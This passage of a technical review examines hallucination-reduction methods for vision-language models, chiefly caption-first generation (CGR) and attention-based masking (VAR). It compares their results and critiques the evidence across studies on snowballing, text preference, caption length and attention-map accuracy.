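Better reading alone seems unlikely to explain VAR's result with LLaVA-NeXT 7B on TextVQA, where token F1 jumped from 27.8% to 63.7% while exact match rose only from 48.4% to 55.2%. This model accounts for more than a third of VAR's total gain in token F1, so VAR's slight lead over CGR on that measure is weak evidence that it is the better method. With Gemma 3 4B, token F1 rose by 5.9 points even though VAR's map located the evidence barely better than chance.

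The tests may also have used too few questions to measure most of the individual gains reliably. All 32 exact match scores without a remedy are whole multiples of 1/128, as they would be with 128 questions per task. The scores for the other versions aren't, so the team may have tested them on a different set of questions. With 128 questions, each baseline score has a standard error of about four points, which is larger than most of the gains for a single model on a single task.

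If those 128 questions happened to be unusually hard, every method would look better than it is. The plain instruction gained only 0.1 points, which is reassuring, assuming it was tested on the same questions as the other methods.

The team's interest in VEA gives more reason to doubt the ranking than the gains. VEA came first on average exact match for every model, but its prompt had an extra instruction, and the team had chosen its layers using examples from TextVQA, one of the four test tasks. CGR and VAR had no comparable tuning, which could have made them look worse next to VEA but wouldn't have made them look better than no remedy.

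The larger limitation is that reading text is a narrow test of hallucination. These questions ask for information that is in the image, so they don't test whether a model will reject a false premise. A wrong answer could be a misread digit on a receipt or an unnecessary refusal, because the prompt told models to say they couldn't answer if they found no relevant evidence. Such a refusal isn't a hallucination, so a method could improve its score by making refusals rarer without reducing hallucination.

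### A later test on pages of text

Zeng and colleagues included both methods in a 2026 study of text converted into images, a technique for fitting long documents into fewer tokens. They asked four models questions about single pages, multi-page documents and records of long conversations. These are the average changes in token F1 over their 12 tasks:

| Model | CGR (points) | VAR (points) |
|---|---|---|
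| Qwen3-VL 8B | −3.3 | −2.9 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | −19.0 | −11.8 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | −5.6 | +0.3 |
| Glyph | −3.7 | +0.2 |

Token F1 fell in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and task with CGR, and in 31 with VAR. The largest drops are far too large to be sampling error. For example, CGR cut Qwen3-VL's score from 63.8% to 29.3% on the 12,836 questions from Natural Questions.

However, this version of CGR left out the image in the second call. The model extracted text while seeing the question, then had to answer from the extract alone or abstain if it found the evidence insufficient. Ghosh and colleagues had already found that models did worse with only their own descriptions than with only the image, so their result would predict a loss.

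Zeng and colleagues' version of VAR highlighted the patches with the most attention and left the rest of the page unchanged. Zeng and colleagues, who were also testing a method of their own, suggest that the older methods did poorly because they play down the surrounding text, which a model needs to understand the page. That can't explain VAR's losses here, since this version didn't alter the surrounding text.

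The results for InternVL3.5 8B are especially puzzling, because CGR raised the same model's exact match score by 3.1 points in the earlier retest. AGLA and VEA also greatly lowered this model's scores on almost every multi-page task. These methods work so differently that a fault in the set-up seems at least as likely as a shared weakness.

VAR loses an average of only 0.8 points across the three models other than InternVL3.5, and nearly all of that loss comes from one task with Qwen3-VL. Two of VAR's other results for Qwen3-VL are identical on both measures, which may be a copying error. CGR still loses an average of 4.2 points across the same three models, so the image seems worth keeping in the second call even when the description is text copied from the image.

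## When does describing the image first cause errors?

In CGR's second call, the model could in principle use the image to spot mistakes in its own description. When researchers planted mistakes to test this, older open models rarely spotted them.

### False statements carried into the answer

Hallucination snowballing is when one false statement leads a model to make others. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measured it with 4,973 questions about everyday photographs. For each question, ChatGPT wrote a detailed description of the image that pointed to a wrong answer. If the question was about the colour of a boy's trousers, for example, the description would give the wrong colour. The model being tested then received this description as if it had written it earlier in the conversation,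 followed by the question. The image was still in its input, so the set-up is very close to CGR's second call.

They also asked each question alone, after a true description, and after an unrelated exchange:

| Model | Question alone (%) | After a true description (%) | After an unrelated exchange (%) | After a false description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 71.2 | 89.3 | 65.4 | 15.0 |
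| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.9 | 87.8 | 74.6 | 20.0 |
| CogVLM | 75.2 | 93.2 | 74.7 | 2.6 |

The unrelated exchange did little harm, so the extra text alone can't explain the large drop. After the false description, LLaVA-1.5 7B gave the planted wrong answer to 78% of the questions it answered correctly when they were asked alone. The 13B version did no better. GPT-4V was much less affected. Its score fell only from 60.5% to 52.0%, and it sometimes corrected the false statement in its reply.

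For LLaVA-1.5 7B, a true description added 18.0 points and a false one removed 56.3. If *p* is the share of descriptions that get the relevant fact right, the gains and losses balance when:

$$18.0\,p = 56.3\,(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.76$$

As a rough estimate, describing the image first would help on balance only if the description got the relevant fact right more than three times in four. A model's own mistakes probably fall mostly on images it would have misread anyway, so they would do less harm than mistakes planted in the description. But the true descriptions in this test always contained the answer, and descriptions in practice often don't.

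Zhong and colleagues also ran a small test with false descriptions that GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 had written themselves. When given a false description before questions they could otherwise answer correctly, the models repeated the error in more than 59% of their answers.

Telling the model to rely on the image didn't help. When the researchers added "Please answer the question based on the given image", LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 15.0% to 13.4%. A change to the way the model chooses its words worked better. The method, residual visual decoding, calculates a second set of scores without the conversation and mixes the two:

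$$s(w) = \alpha\, s_{\text{without conversation}}(w) + (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{with conversation}}(w)$$

The weight α is larger when seeing the image changes the model's prediction a lot. This weighting raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy to 32.8%, still less than half its accuracy on the question alone. A higher α would protect the answer more, but at α = 1 the description has no influence, so writing it is pointless.

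### Telling the model to look again

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, tested newer models on 2,000 conversations of six turns each. The third question assumes something false about the image, and the next two build on it. The last one tells the model to look closely at the image again. These are the results for five of the 11 models:

| Model | Turn 1, plain question (%) | Turn 3, false premise (%) | Turn 5, reasoning from the premise (%) | Turn 6, look again (%) |
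|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 61.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 61.7 | 51.5 | 5.1 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 51.0 | 10.6 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 46.7 | 49.4 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 65.2 | 76.4 |

Here, as in MMVU, the false information comes from the user's questions rather than a description. But the last turn comes closest to testing whether a model can check earlier text against the image. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the visual information remains available throughout but that the conversation suppresses it.

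The recovery is probably smaller than it looks, because each turn asks a different question. Nine of the 11 models did better in turn 6 than on the plain question in turn 1, which came before anyone had misled them, so the last questions may be easier. The instruction to look again is also a hint that something was wrong. An automatic check would have to give that hint every time, even when the description was right, and a model might then change true statements to false ones.

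Residual visual decoding made almost no difference in this test, raising Qwen2.5-VL 7B's accuracy in turn 5 from 3.15% to 3.30%. Jiang and colleagues' own method, which adds image information back in the middle layers and adjusts the output scores, reached 3.50%.

### When the text and the image conflict

Snowballing depends on the model following the text when the image contradicts it. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this preference directly in *Words or Vision*. They had GPT-4o write a true and a false description for each question, then gave ten models the image with one of the two descriptions and a warning that the text might contain errors.

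To measure the preference, they used only questions on which a model gave one answer from the image alone and a different one from the text alone. They then gave it both:

$$\text{text preference} = \frac{\text{answers matching the text}}{\text{answers matching the text} + \text{answers matching the image}}$$

These are some of the results with false descriptions, on 1,000 general questions about photographs:

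| Model | Accuracy, image only (%) | Accuracy, false description added (%) | Text preference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 |

LLaVA-NeXT 7B is in the same series as the model Liu, Liang and colleagues used to test CGR. With a preference this strong, keeping the image in the second call offers little protection against a false description.

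A model with a low text preference can still lose much of its accuracy when the text is false. Qwen2-VL 7B and GPT-4o had about the same text preference, but Qwen2-VL lost 35 points of accuracy and GPT-4o lost eight. The measure ignores answers that match neither the image nor the text, so the false text may have led Qwen2-VL to give a third answer.

Instructions again had little effect. Telling Qwen2-VL 7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its text preference only from 16.8% to 14.2%. The preference was stronger when the text was more relevant to the question, which is a problem for CGR because a description of the image is usually relevant. It was also stronger when the text came before the image. That is a reason to put the description after the image, but Deng and colleagues didn't test this with descriptions the models wrote themselves.

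### Details left out

A description can also mislead without containing anything false. *Read Before You Use* (Kim, Min and Jung, 2026) uses questions about an AI agent's stored memories, which include screenshots, game scenes and photographs. The researchers asked models to describe each image in three to six sentences, in enough detail for someone who couldn't see it to answer questions about it. As in CGR, the models wrote these descriptions without knowing the question.

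Kim and colleagues then gave Qwen3-VL 4B different versions of the same memories. They used 245 questions that a judge model considered answerable from the dataset's own reference captions and the stored text. The same judge checked whether the new captions still contained enough information:

| Version of the memory | Enough information (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | – | 53.9 |
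| Reference captions in place of the images | 100 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B's captions in place of the images | 67.3 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini's captions in place of the images | 60.8 | 46.9 |
| Images with Qwen3-VL 4B's captions added | – | 52.1 |

The reference captions show how much text can help when it contains the right facts, but the choice of questions guaranteed that these captions contained them. Qwen3-VL's own captions were inadequate for about a third of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini's were no better.

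Adding captions while keeping the images avoided most of the loss from replacing the images with captions. The remaining difference of 1.8 points is about four questions and could be chance, but there is no sign that the captions helped. The researchers placed each caption just before its image, an order that Deng and colleagues found increases reliance on text. CGR might do better with a single image placed before its caption.

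The missing details were often small. One question was what showed that a plan on a whiteboard was still under discussion. The answer was the crossed-out dates in the corner. Qwen3-VL's caption listed the dates but didn't mention that they were crossed out, and GPT-4o-mini's caption left out those dates.

Here is an invented example of how an omission could produce a wrong answer under CGR. A photograph shows the door of a café with two credit card stickers on the glass. Below them is a small handwritten note: "Card machine broken, cash only." In the first call, the model writes:

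*A green café door with Visa and Mastercard stickers. A sign gives the opening hours as 8 am to 6 pm. A bicycle is leaning against the wall.*

Suppose a user asks, "Can I pay by card?", and the model would answer "no" from the photograph alone because of the note. With CGR, the model also receives a description that mentions the stickers but not the note. If it gives more weight to text than to the image, it may answer "yes".

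Every sentence in the description is true, so checking each one against the image would find nothing wrong. Showing the model the question first would probably work here, but it would remove CGR's protection against false premises. A possible compromise, which none of these studies tested, is to give the first call only the topic, such as "payment", without the question's wording.

### Why longer descriptions contain more invented objects

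The obvious way to prevent omissions is to write more, but longer descriptions tend to be less accurate. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, asked two older models for short and long captions of everyday photographs:

| Request | InstructBLIP, CHAIR_i (%) | InstructBLIP, CHAIR_s (%) | mPLUG-Owl, CHAIR_i (%) | mPLUG-Owl, CHAIR_s (%) |
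|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short caption | 2.4 | 3.1 | 22.8 | 60.6 |
| Textual summary | 5.0 | 6.5 | 23.0 | 61.3 |
| Detailed description | 27.0 | 60.9 | 26.0 | 71.4 |
| Detailed textual summary | 25.8 | 59.1 | 24.3 | 66.3 |

In this paper, CHAIR_s is the share of captions that contain a false object, so it would rise with caption length even if each object were equally reliable. If 3% of named objects are false, a caption that names three objects has a 9% chance of including a false one, and a caption that names twelve has a 31% chance. CHAIR_i is the better measure because it counts individual objects. For InstructBLIP, it rose from 2.4% to 27.0%, so the objects it named became much less reliable.

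Nguyen and colleagues describe the increase as about tenfold, but that applies only to InstructBLIP. The rates for mPLUG-Owl were high whatever the prompt, possibly because it wrote long captions even when asked for short ones.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* that a model tries to make its response complete without repeating itself, and starts inventing things when it runs out of objects it can recognise. They think this, rather than length, is the real cause of hallucinations in longer responses. They tested the idea on 500 photographs with three models. In one experiment, they cropped the images to about a third of their area, leaving less to describe. In another, they put two sentences describing the image in the prompt and asked for other details. In both, the invented objects appeared earlier in the response.

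This fits their explanation, since errors caused by length alone would stay near the end. However, the experiments measured where the invented objects appeared relative to the response's length, not how many there were.

If they are right, CGR's prompt may cause some errors. It calls for a description of text, people, activities and events in every image, including images that have none of these. Allowing the model to write "none" under a heading might make it less likely to invent something to put there.

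Asking a model to be cautious can also make it leave out real objects. Nguyen and colleagues put instructions designed to reduce hallucination before the request for a caption. InstructBLIP then invented fewer objects, with CHAIR_i falling from 25.8% to 20.9%, but the share of real objects it mentioned also fell, from 71.3% to 63.1%.

Another possible check is to have the model describe the image several times and keep only what the descriptions agree on. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest this would miss many errors. They gave each model five different prompts per image, and about 70% of the hallucinated objects appeared in at least two of the five responses. Missing these objects matters because invented objects are especially likely to affect the answer. In Zhong and colleagues' test, models accepted them almost 100% of the time.

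### Long reasoning and scattered attention

Some models also become less accurate when they reason at length before answering. In 2024, Yu and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to VizWiz's questions from blind people. CogVLM's accuracy dropped from 53.54% to 28.86% and Gemini's from 50.28% to 22.82%, while LLaVA's barely changed.

The scoring may have exaggerated CogVLM's loss. VizWiz answers had to match the correct ones, and a model that writes out its reasoning may not give its answer in the expected form. On MM-Vet, where GPT graded the answers, CogVLM lost only 1.6 points. But Gemini's score on MM-Vet fell from 59.0 to 30.6, so answer format can't explain all the losses.

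Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, attribute such losses to scattered attention. They found that models often described the image correctly in their reasoning and still gave a wrong answer, with much of the description about irrelevant areas. To measure focus, they compared attention to the evidence region with attention to the image as a whole:

$$\text{focus} = \frac{\text{average attention per patch in the evidence region}}{\text{average attention per patch in the whole image}}$$

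If patches in the evidence region get an average attention of 0.003 and patches overall get 0.001, the focus is 3. A value of 1 means the evidence patches get no more attention than the average patch.

Seven models answered 1,450 TextVQA questions with three prompts: a request for a direct answer, a request for reasoning first, and an instruction to focus on the areas related to the question before reasoning. Focus and accuracy were both lowest with the plain reasoning prompt and highest with the prompt about relevant areas.

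Peng and colleagues describe attention as drifting away from the evidence during reasoning, but they measured focus at the last token of the question, before the model had written any reasoning. The difference in focus must come from the wording of the prompt, so it can't show how attention changes as the reasoning gets longer.

*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) has more direct evidence about length. It reports that stopping the reasoning early could correct about 32% of the perceptual errors, which suggests that some models start with the right information and then lose it.

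The success of the prompt about relevant areas supports tying a description to the question. Yet Peng and colleagues' tests of scene-graph prompting, which also shows the model the question before it describes the image, point the other way. On HaloQuest, a hallucination test that includes questions with false premises, it made all three models much worse:

| Model | Without a scene graph (%) | With a scene graph (%) |
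|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 58.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 66.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 53.8 | 29.3 |

It also lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 9.4 points in all five of their comparisons on two other benchmarks. By contrast, Mitra and colleagues had found gains with older models. False premises may have got into the scene graphs on HaloQuest, but the overall scores aren't enough to confirm that. Unlike a scene-graph prompt, a prompt to focus on the relevant area doesn't require a list of objects and relationships, so the model writes less and has fewer opportunities for error.

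### Descriptions of images that aren't there

A model may even describe an image it never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from visual questions in 20 categories and counted how often models described visual details without expressing doubt. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did so more than 60% of the time on average. With the kind of extra instructions that researchers often use in evaluations, the rate was 90% to 100% for most models.

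The invented details could be as specific as a licence plate number. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that didn't exist, it reported diseases more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis.

With CGR, a failed upload could therefore lead to a detailed description of nothing, which the second call would use as evidence. Software can prevent this by checking that an image is attached. It is harder to tell whether a model that does have the image is actually using it. On six common benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy when Asadi and colleagues removed the images. A plausible description and a correct answer are thus weak evidence that the model used the image. (MMVU seems less vulnerable, since the three models in its control experiment lost most of their score without the images.)

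One way to check whether an answer depends on the image is to ask the same question with and without it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label answers that may not depend on the image, and tests whether the model's internal vectors can also be used to identify them. The label is approximate because a model may give the same answer both times even if it uses the image when it has it. For example, it might guess that a banana is yellow without the image and then see that it is.

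One could apply the same comparison to CGR's first call. If the model writes "a white plate on a wooden table" both with and without the photograph, that phrase may well come from patterns in its training data, and the second call should give it less weight.

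## When does masking hide or miss the evidence?

VAR takes its mask from the attention of the same model that answers the question. If the model attended to the wrong part of the image, the mask de-emphasizes the right part, and the model will probably repeat the mistake in the second call.

In the invented example of the café door, a model might attend mostly to the two credit card stickers and hardly at all to the note about the broken card machine. A mask based on this attention would leave the stickers clear and make the note, the only evidence against paying by card, harder to read. CGR could also lead to the wrong answer, but it would leave the photograph intact.

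VAR is therefore best suited to errors where the model attends to the evidence but still answers wrongly. It helps little when the model has overlooked the evidence, and it cannot distinguish between the two cases.

### How well VAR's map finds the evidence

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared several attention maps with the evidence regions that people had marked in the four reading tasks. These are the average AUROC scores, where 50 is chance:

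| Model | VAR (final layer) | Average of all layers | Average of the later half | VEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 70.8 | 75.9 | 78.0 | 83.6 |
| LLaVA 13B | 72.1 | 76.3 | 76.9 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 75.2 | 68.5 | 79.5 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 65.7 | 57.0 | 67.6 | 79.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.2 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.2 | 61.8 | 68.1 | 81.2 |

VAR performs best with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, where it ranks a patch of evidence above a patch from elsewhere about three times in four. With Gemma 3 4B, it does so barely more than half the time, and its score on infographics is 48.5, slightly worse than a random ranking.

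Much of the problem comes from using the final layer. Averaging the later half of the layers works better for all six models and requires no marked examples, and averaging all the layers works better for four of the six. The best layers are around the middle in LLaVA, near the end in Qwen and at regular intervals in Gemma, so no fixed choice suits every model. *Same Attention, Different Truths* reports that in LLaVA-1.5 7B, attention to the image falls again from layer 28 onwards, while attention to text rises. VAR takes its map from this last stage.

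These scores also come from questions whose answer is usually text in one place. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, looked at objects instead. They took the 20% of Qwen2.5-VL 7B's visual tokens that received the most attention and measured what share of the tokens covering a described object were among them. The share was 28.8% for small objects, 25.1% for medium ones and 21.2% for large ones. A random 20% of the tokens would include 20% of the object's tokens on average, so the result for large objects is close to chance, although the team concludes that models can "reasonably" see the objects.

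But the most attended tokens clearly matter to the answer. Blocking the text from attending to the most attended 10% of visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 7B cut accuracy on TextVQA by more than half. Blocking the other 90% made little difference.

These results are compatible if attention shows which tokens a model uses but not exactly where the evidence is in the picture, since the token for a patch of wall may carry details of the sign next to it. A method that blocks tokens can still work in that case, but VAR changes pixels, so it needs the right location in the picture.

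The amount of attention is no better as a sign of a correct answer. In an example from *When Looking Is Not Enough*, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether a cricket bat is under the batter's body. Its attention to the image peaks in the same layer that produces the wrong answer. Across a set of hallucinated answers, the layer with the most attention to the image favoured the right answer only 7.7% of the time. (That figure is partly built in, because the set contains only questions that the model ended up getting wrong.)

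### Better answers from a poor map

If VAR helps by pointing the model to the evidence, it should help most where its map is best. For four models, Liu, Chen and colleagues report both the accuracy of the model's own map and the change in its answers:

| Model | AUROC of VAR's map | Gain in exact match (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 75.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 65.7 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.2 | 4.1 |
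| Gemma 3 4B | 51.2 | 1.3 |

The individual tasks show no relationship between map accuracy and gain either. Gemma 3 27B gained 7.5 points on infographics, the largest gain, with a map that scored 51.5. Qwen2.5-VL 32B gained only 0.4 points on photographs, with a map that scored 80.6. Across the 16 combinations of model and task, the correlation is 0.01. The gains are noisy enough to hide a modest relationship, but a strong one should have been visible.

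Across methods, however, those with more accurate maps had larger average gains. On the same four models, VAR had the least accurate maps and gained 2.4 points, AGLA gained 4.4, and VEA had the most accurate maps and gained 5.5. But these methods differ in much more than their maps. For example, VEA changes the prompt, and AGLA also uses the original image.

The obvious test is to give VAR a random mask of the same size and strength, but the published comparisons on MMVU and the reading tasks don't include one. Liu, Chen and colleagues used random masks only to damage images before testing VEA. LLaVA-NeXT 7B's accuracy on TextVQA was about 48% on intact images and, judging by the relative gain they report, below 12% with 30% of the patches hidden at random.

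A random hard mask can severely damage text. This makes the Gemma models' gains harder to explain, because a near-random map that removed much of the image should have sharply lowered their scores. Perhaps the mask kept most of the image, or dimmed regions instead of removing them. If so, the gains probably came from something other than finding the evidence.

Controls for related methods give mixed answers. With AGLA, as described earlier, masking random pixels produced about 40% of the full gain. Liu, Choi and colleagues found no such benefit for their own method, adaptive information flow (AIF), which leaves the pixels alone and stops the text from attending to visual tokens that it rates as irrelevant. They tested LLaVA-1.5 7B on small details (V*), everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) and counting (CountBench):

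| Visual tokens blocked | V* (%) | RealWorldQA (%) | CountBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 55.6 | 47.0 |
| Random | 40.3 | 55.7 | 45.6 |
| Those rated most relevant | 38.7 | 53.2 | 45.2 |
| Those rated least relevant (AIF) | 50.3 | 60.5 | 50.1 |

Here the choice of tokens accounts for the whole gain. This is good evidence that removing distractions can help, but it doesn't show that VAR's gains have the same cause, because AIF uses a different map and a different kind of mask.

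### Questions that need more than one region

A mask may also help with some questions and harm others. The scores that Liu, Liang and colleagues report for MMVU's 12 categories can be converted into pairs. These are the seven categories most relevant here, with LLaVA-1.6 7B's results before and after VAR:

| Category | Pairs | Both questions right | Positive question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posture | 84 | 49 → 56 | 67 → 72 |
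| Activity | 90 | 53 → 59 | 76 → 72 |
| Position | 71 | 16 → 19 | 34 → 38 |
| Number | 81 | 28 → 26 | 46 → 41 |
| Presence | 83 | 47 → 43 | 63 → 60 |
| Shape | 72 | 39 → 34 | 56 → 55 |
| Relationships | 71 | 27 → 22 | 38 → 39 |

These counts are small. Even if VAR lost five pairs on relationships and gained none, an exact McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.06. The best case for posture, seven gains and no losses, would give 0.016. The significance threshold corrected for 12 categories would be about 0.004, so no single category provides reliable evidence.

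Still, masks are likely to cause trouble with several of these questions. To confirm that a scene contains no bench, a model has to check everywhere a bench could be. Attention weights always add up to 1, so some regions receive weight even when the object is absent. The attention map may then highlight whatever looks most like a bench and give little weight to the empty ground that would show there isn't one.

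To count objects correctly, a model must see every instance. If four cups are on a table and a fifth is on a shelf behind it, a map that covers only the table makes "four" a more likely answer. In the MMVU test, the model answered five fewer positive questions correctly in the number category, while the number of misled pairs fell from 18 to 15. This is consistent with the mask making counting harder without making the model easier to mislead.

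To answer a question about a relationship, the model needs to see both objects and often the space between them. But on MMVU, it answered positive relationship questions about as well as before. Its score fell because misled pairs rose from 11 to 17.

One possible explanation is that VAR makes a new map for each question, so a false premise can affect the mask. If a question wrongly assumes that a man is holding a dog's lead, the map may highlight his hand and the dog and give less weight to the woman who is holding the lead. CGR's first call avoids this because it leaves out the question.

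Two categories don't fit this pattern, however. Shape lost five pairs even though it usually concerns a single object. Position, which should depend on the surroundings, gained three, but that gain disappeared when the team added CGR. The published version of VAR also applies only a pale tint, too weak to hide anything, so if the category losses are real, they probably come from a change in what the model attends to or from the overall loss of contrast.

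Some evidence from other methods supports the general concern. Liu, Choi and colleagues note that cropping an image does little to improve answers to questions about relationships or counting. AIF, by contrast, raised LLaVA's counting accuracy by 3.1 points. It keeps the whole image, and visual tokens can still attend to those masked from the text, so a token for one cup can take in information about the others.

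A mask with a cut-off can also remove relevant objects when several are prominent. Suppose a question asks whether two umbrellas are the same colour. The patches of one get an attention weight of 0.010, those of the other 0.004, and the background 0.0005. A rule that keeps only patches above half the maximum weight would remove the second umbrella, even though it received eight times as much attention as the background. The model would then have to compare the colours without seeing the second umbrella.

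Some masking methods produce the same image whatever the question is. Yu and colleagues describe one called FGVP, which divides an image into objects and blurs everything outside the selected segments. If someone asks for the street name on a distant sign, FGVP may have blurred the sign because it wasn't part of a segmented object. SoM, which caused the large drop on TextVQA described earlier, has the same weakness.

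### When the most attended region causes the error

VAR is based on the assumption that the most attended regions contain the evidence and the others are distractions. *Same Attention, Different Truths* reports cases in which the opposite is true. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.5 7B to describe 500 photographs and identified the words in its descriptions that named objects missing from the photographs. For each of these words, they masked the image patches that had received the most attention in layers 20 to 27 and had the model write the description again.

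Masking the patches made the hallucinated object disappear in about two thirds of cases. The masked patches were often blurry or ambiguous. For example, a round, ceramic-looking area had led the model to mention a "bowl", and a dark, blurry rectangle had led it to mention a "cell phone". VAR would be counterproductive in these cases, because it would preserve the ambiguous patch and play down the surroundings that might have shown what it really was.

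In the other third, the object remained and the model's attention moved elsewhere. For example, a description of a kitchen might still mention a microwave because microwaves are common in kitchens. Masking is unlikely to correct such an error, because the word doesn't depend on any particular patch of the image.

The two-thirds figure may be too high. Any change to an image can alter a long description, so some of the objects would probably have disappeared if the researchers had masked random patches instead, and the two-to-one ratio is not adjusted for this.

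The researchers turned this finding into a method that masks the suspicious patches and, if the object persists, gives more weight to what the patches encode. It reduced LLaVA-1.5 7B's CHAIR_i from 20.4% to 10.0%. On AMBER, another test of image descriptions, the share of real objects mentioned hardly changed, at 51.2% compared with 51.0%, so the model didn't become more accurate simply by mentioning fewer things. These results are for the whole method, and masking alone may achieve less.

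The method also has to identify unreliable regions. It uses a technique called the logit lens, which passes the attended visual tokens through the model's own output layer to find the word each token most resembles. If the model writes "cell phone" but none of the attended tokens resembles a phone, the method flags the word as a possible hallucination. On 500 descriptions, this check found about 80% of the hallucinated objects, and about 79% of the objects it flagged were hallucinations.

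AIF identifies distractions in another way. For each visual token, Liu, Choi and colleagues take the strongest attention it receives from any word in each layer, *d*, and calculate how evenly this is spread across the layers:

$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_{l} p_l \log p_l, \qquad p_l = \frac{d_l}{\sum_k d_k}$$

If a token gets 70% of its attention in one of four layers and 10% in each of the others, its entropy is 0.94. A token with 25% in each layer has an entropy of 1.39. AIF would block the token with the higher entropy first, because tokens for relevant objects tend to stand out in particular layers, while distracting ones get attention more irregularly across the layers.

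This measure ignores how much total attention a token gets, so a token with a lot of attention can still count as a distraction. It was also better at finding objects than ranking tokens by attention. The 20% of tokens with the lowest entropy included 49.7% of the tokens for small objects, while the 20% with the most attention included 28.8%. For large objects, the figures were 31.0% and 21.2%.

Another use for a mask is to test an answer. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, hide the most attended part of the image and measure how much more uncertain the model becomes:

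$$\text{dependence on the region} = H_{\text{masked}} - H_{\text{original}}$$

Here *H* is the entropy of the model's word probabilities, which is high when the model is unsure. If *H* rises from 0.3 to 0.9 when a region is hidden, the answer depended on that region. If *H* rises only to 0.35, the model is almost as confident without the region, which suggests that the answer came from learned language patterns.

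The team combined this measure with the model's original uncertainty to predict which answers were right. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the AUROC of these predictions was 78.6 when the mask covered the evidence that people had marked, 77.8 when it covered the most attended patches, and 73.3 when it was random. Blanking the whole image gave 75.2. The random mask scored lowest, so the mask's location matters for predicting which answers are right.

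It also suggests that attention from suitable layers can locate the evidence fairly well. Park and colleagues used middle and later layers, such as layers 10 to 25 of LLaVA-1.5 7B. But their example masks hid 60% of the patches, and a mask that large can cover the evidence much more easily than a small one.

This test can also miss hallucinations. If an ambiguous round patch leads the model to invent a bowl, hiding the patch will lower the model's confidence in the bowl. The test would then treat the invented bowl as well supported by the image.

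### Ways to limit the damage

A soft mask leaves the evidence visible even when the map is wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that darkening the background too strongly made VEA less effective because it removed too much context. However, a mask soft enough to preserve the evidence and context may not reduce hallucination.

Keeping the original image alongside the masked copy, as AGLA does, may let the model recover what the mask hid. A bad mask still influences the answer, especially when the masked copy is weighted more heavily than the original. The original would help most with questions about absence and counting.

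Another option is to let the model reject the mask, as Yu and colleagues did, but the model that judges the highlight may overlook the same things as the model that made it. On the café door, the highlighted stickers do seem to support "yes", so the model would have no obvious reason to go back to the original image.

A more thorough solution is to replace the attention map. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Model Where to Look*, build theirs from what the visual tokens encode, using the same logit lens. Their method, Vision-Guided Attention (VGA), picks out the objects named in a question and finds the probability that each visual token gives to each object's name. It then scales these probabilities to add up to 1 and adds them to the model's attention:

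$$G_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad \hat{a}_i = a_i + \beta\, G_i$$

Suppose the question is about a cat, and three patches give "cat" probabilities of 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. Their *G* values are 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025. With β at its usual setting of 0.2, VGA adds 0.15, 0.045 and 0.005 to their attention weights. (The full method also varies the amount between attention heads.) The first patch now gets much more attention, even if the model had nearly ignored it.

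VGA doesn't hide any of the image, so a bad map can distract the model but can't remove the evidence. If a question names several objects, VGA makes a separate map for each and takes the highest value at every patch, so that the most prominent object doesn't crowd out the others, as it could with the two umbrellas. On 500 photographs, VGA's maps matched the objects better than LLaVA-1.5 7B's attention in layer 14 did, especially for large objects, where attention tended to cover only a part.

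On POPE's adversarial questions, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 77.0% for LLaVA-1.5 7B, but only from 84.8% to 84.9% for Qwen2.5-VL. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that LLaVA wrongly answered "yes" for about 37% of absent objects, down from 51%. It also recognised about 91% of the objects that were present, down from 94%. Part of the improvement therefore comes from answering "no" more often.

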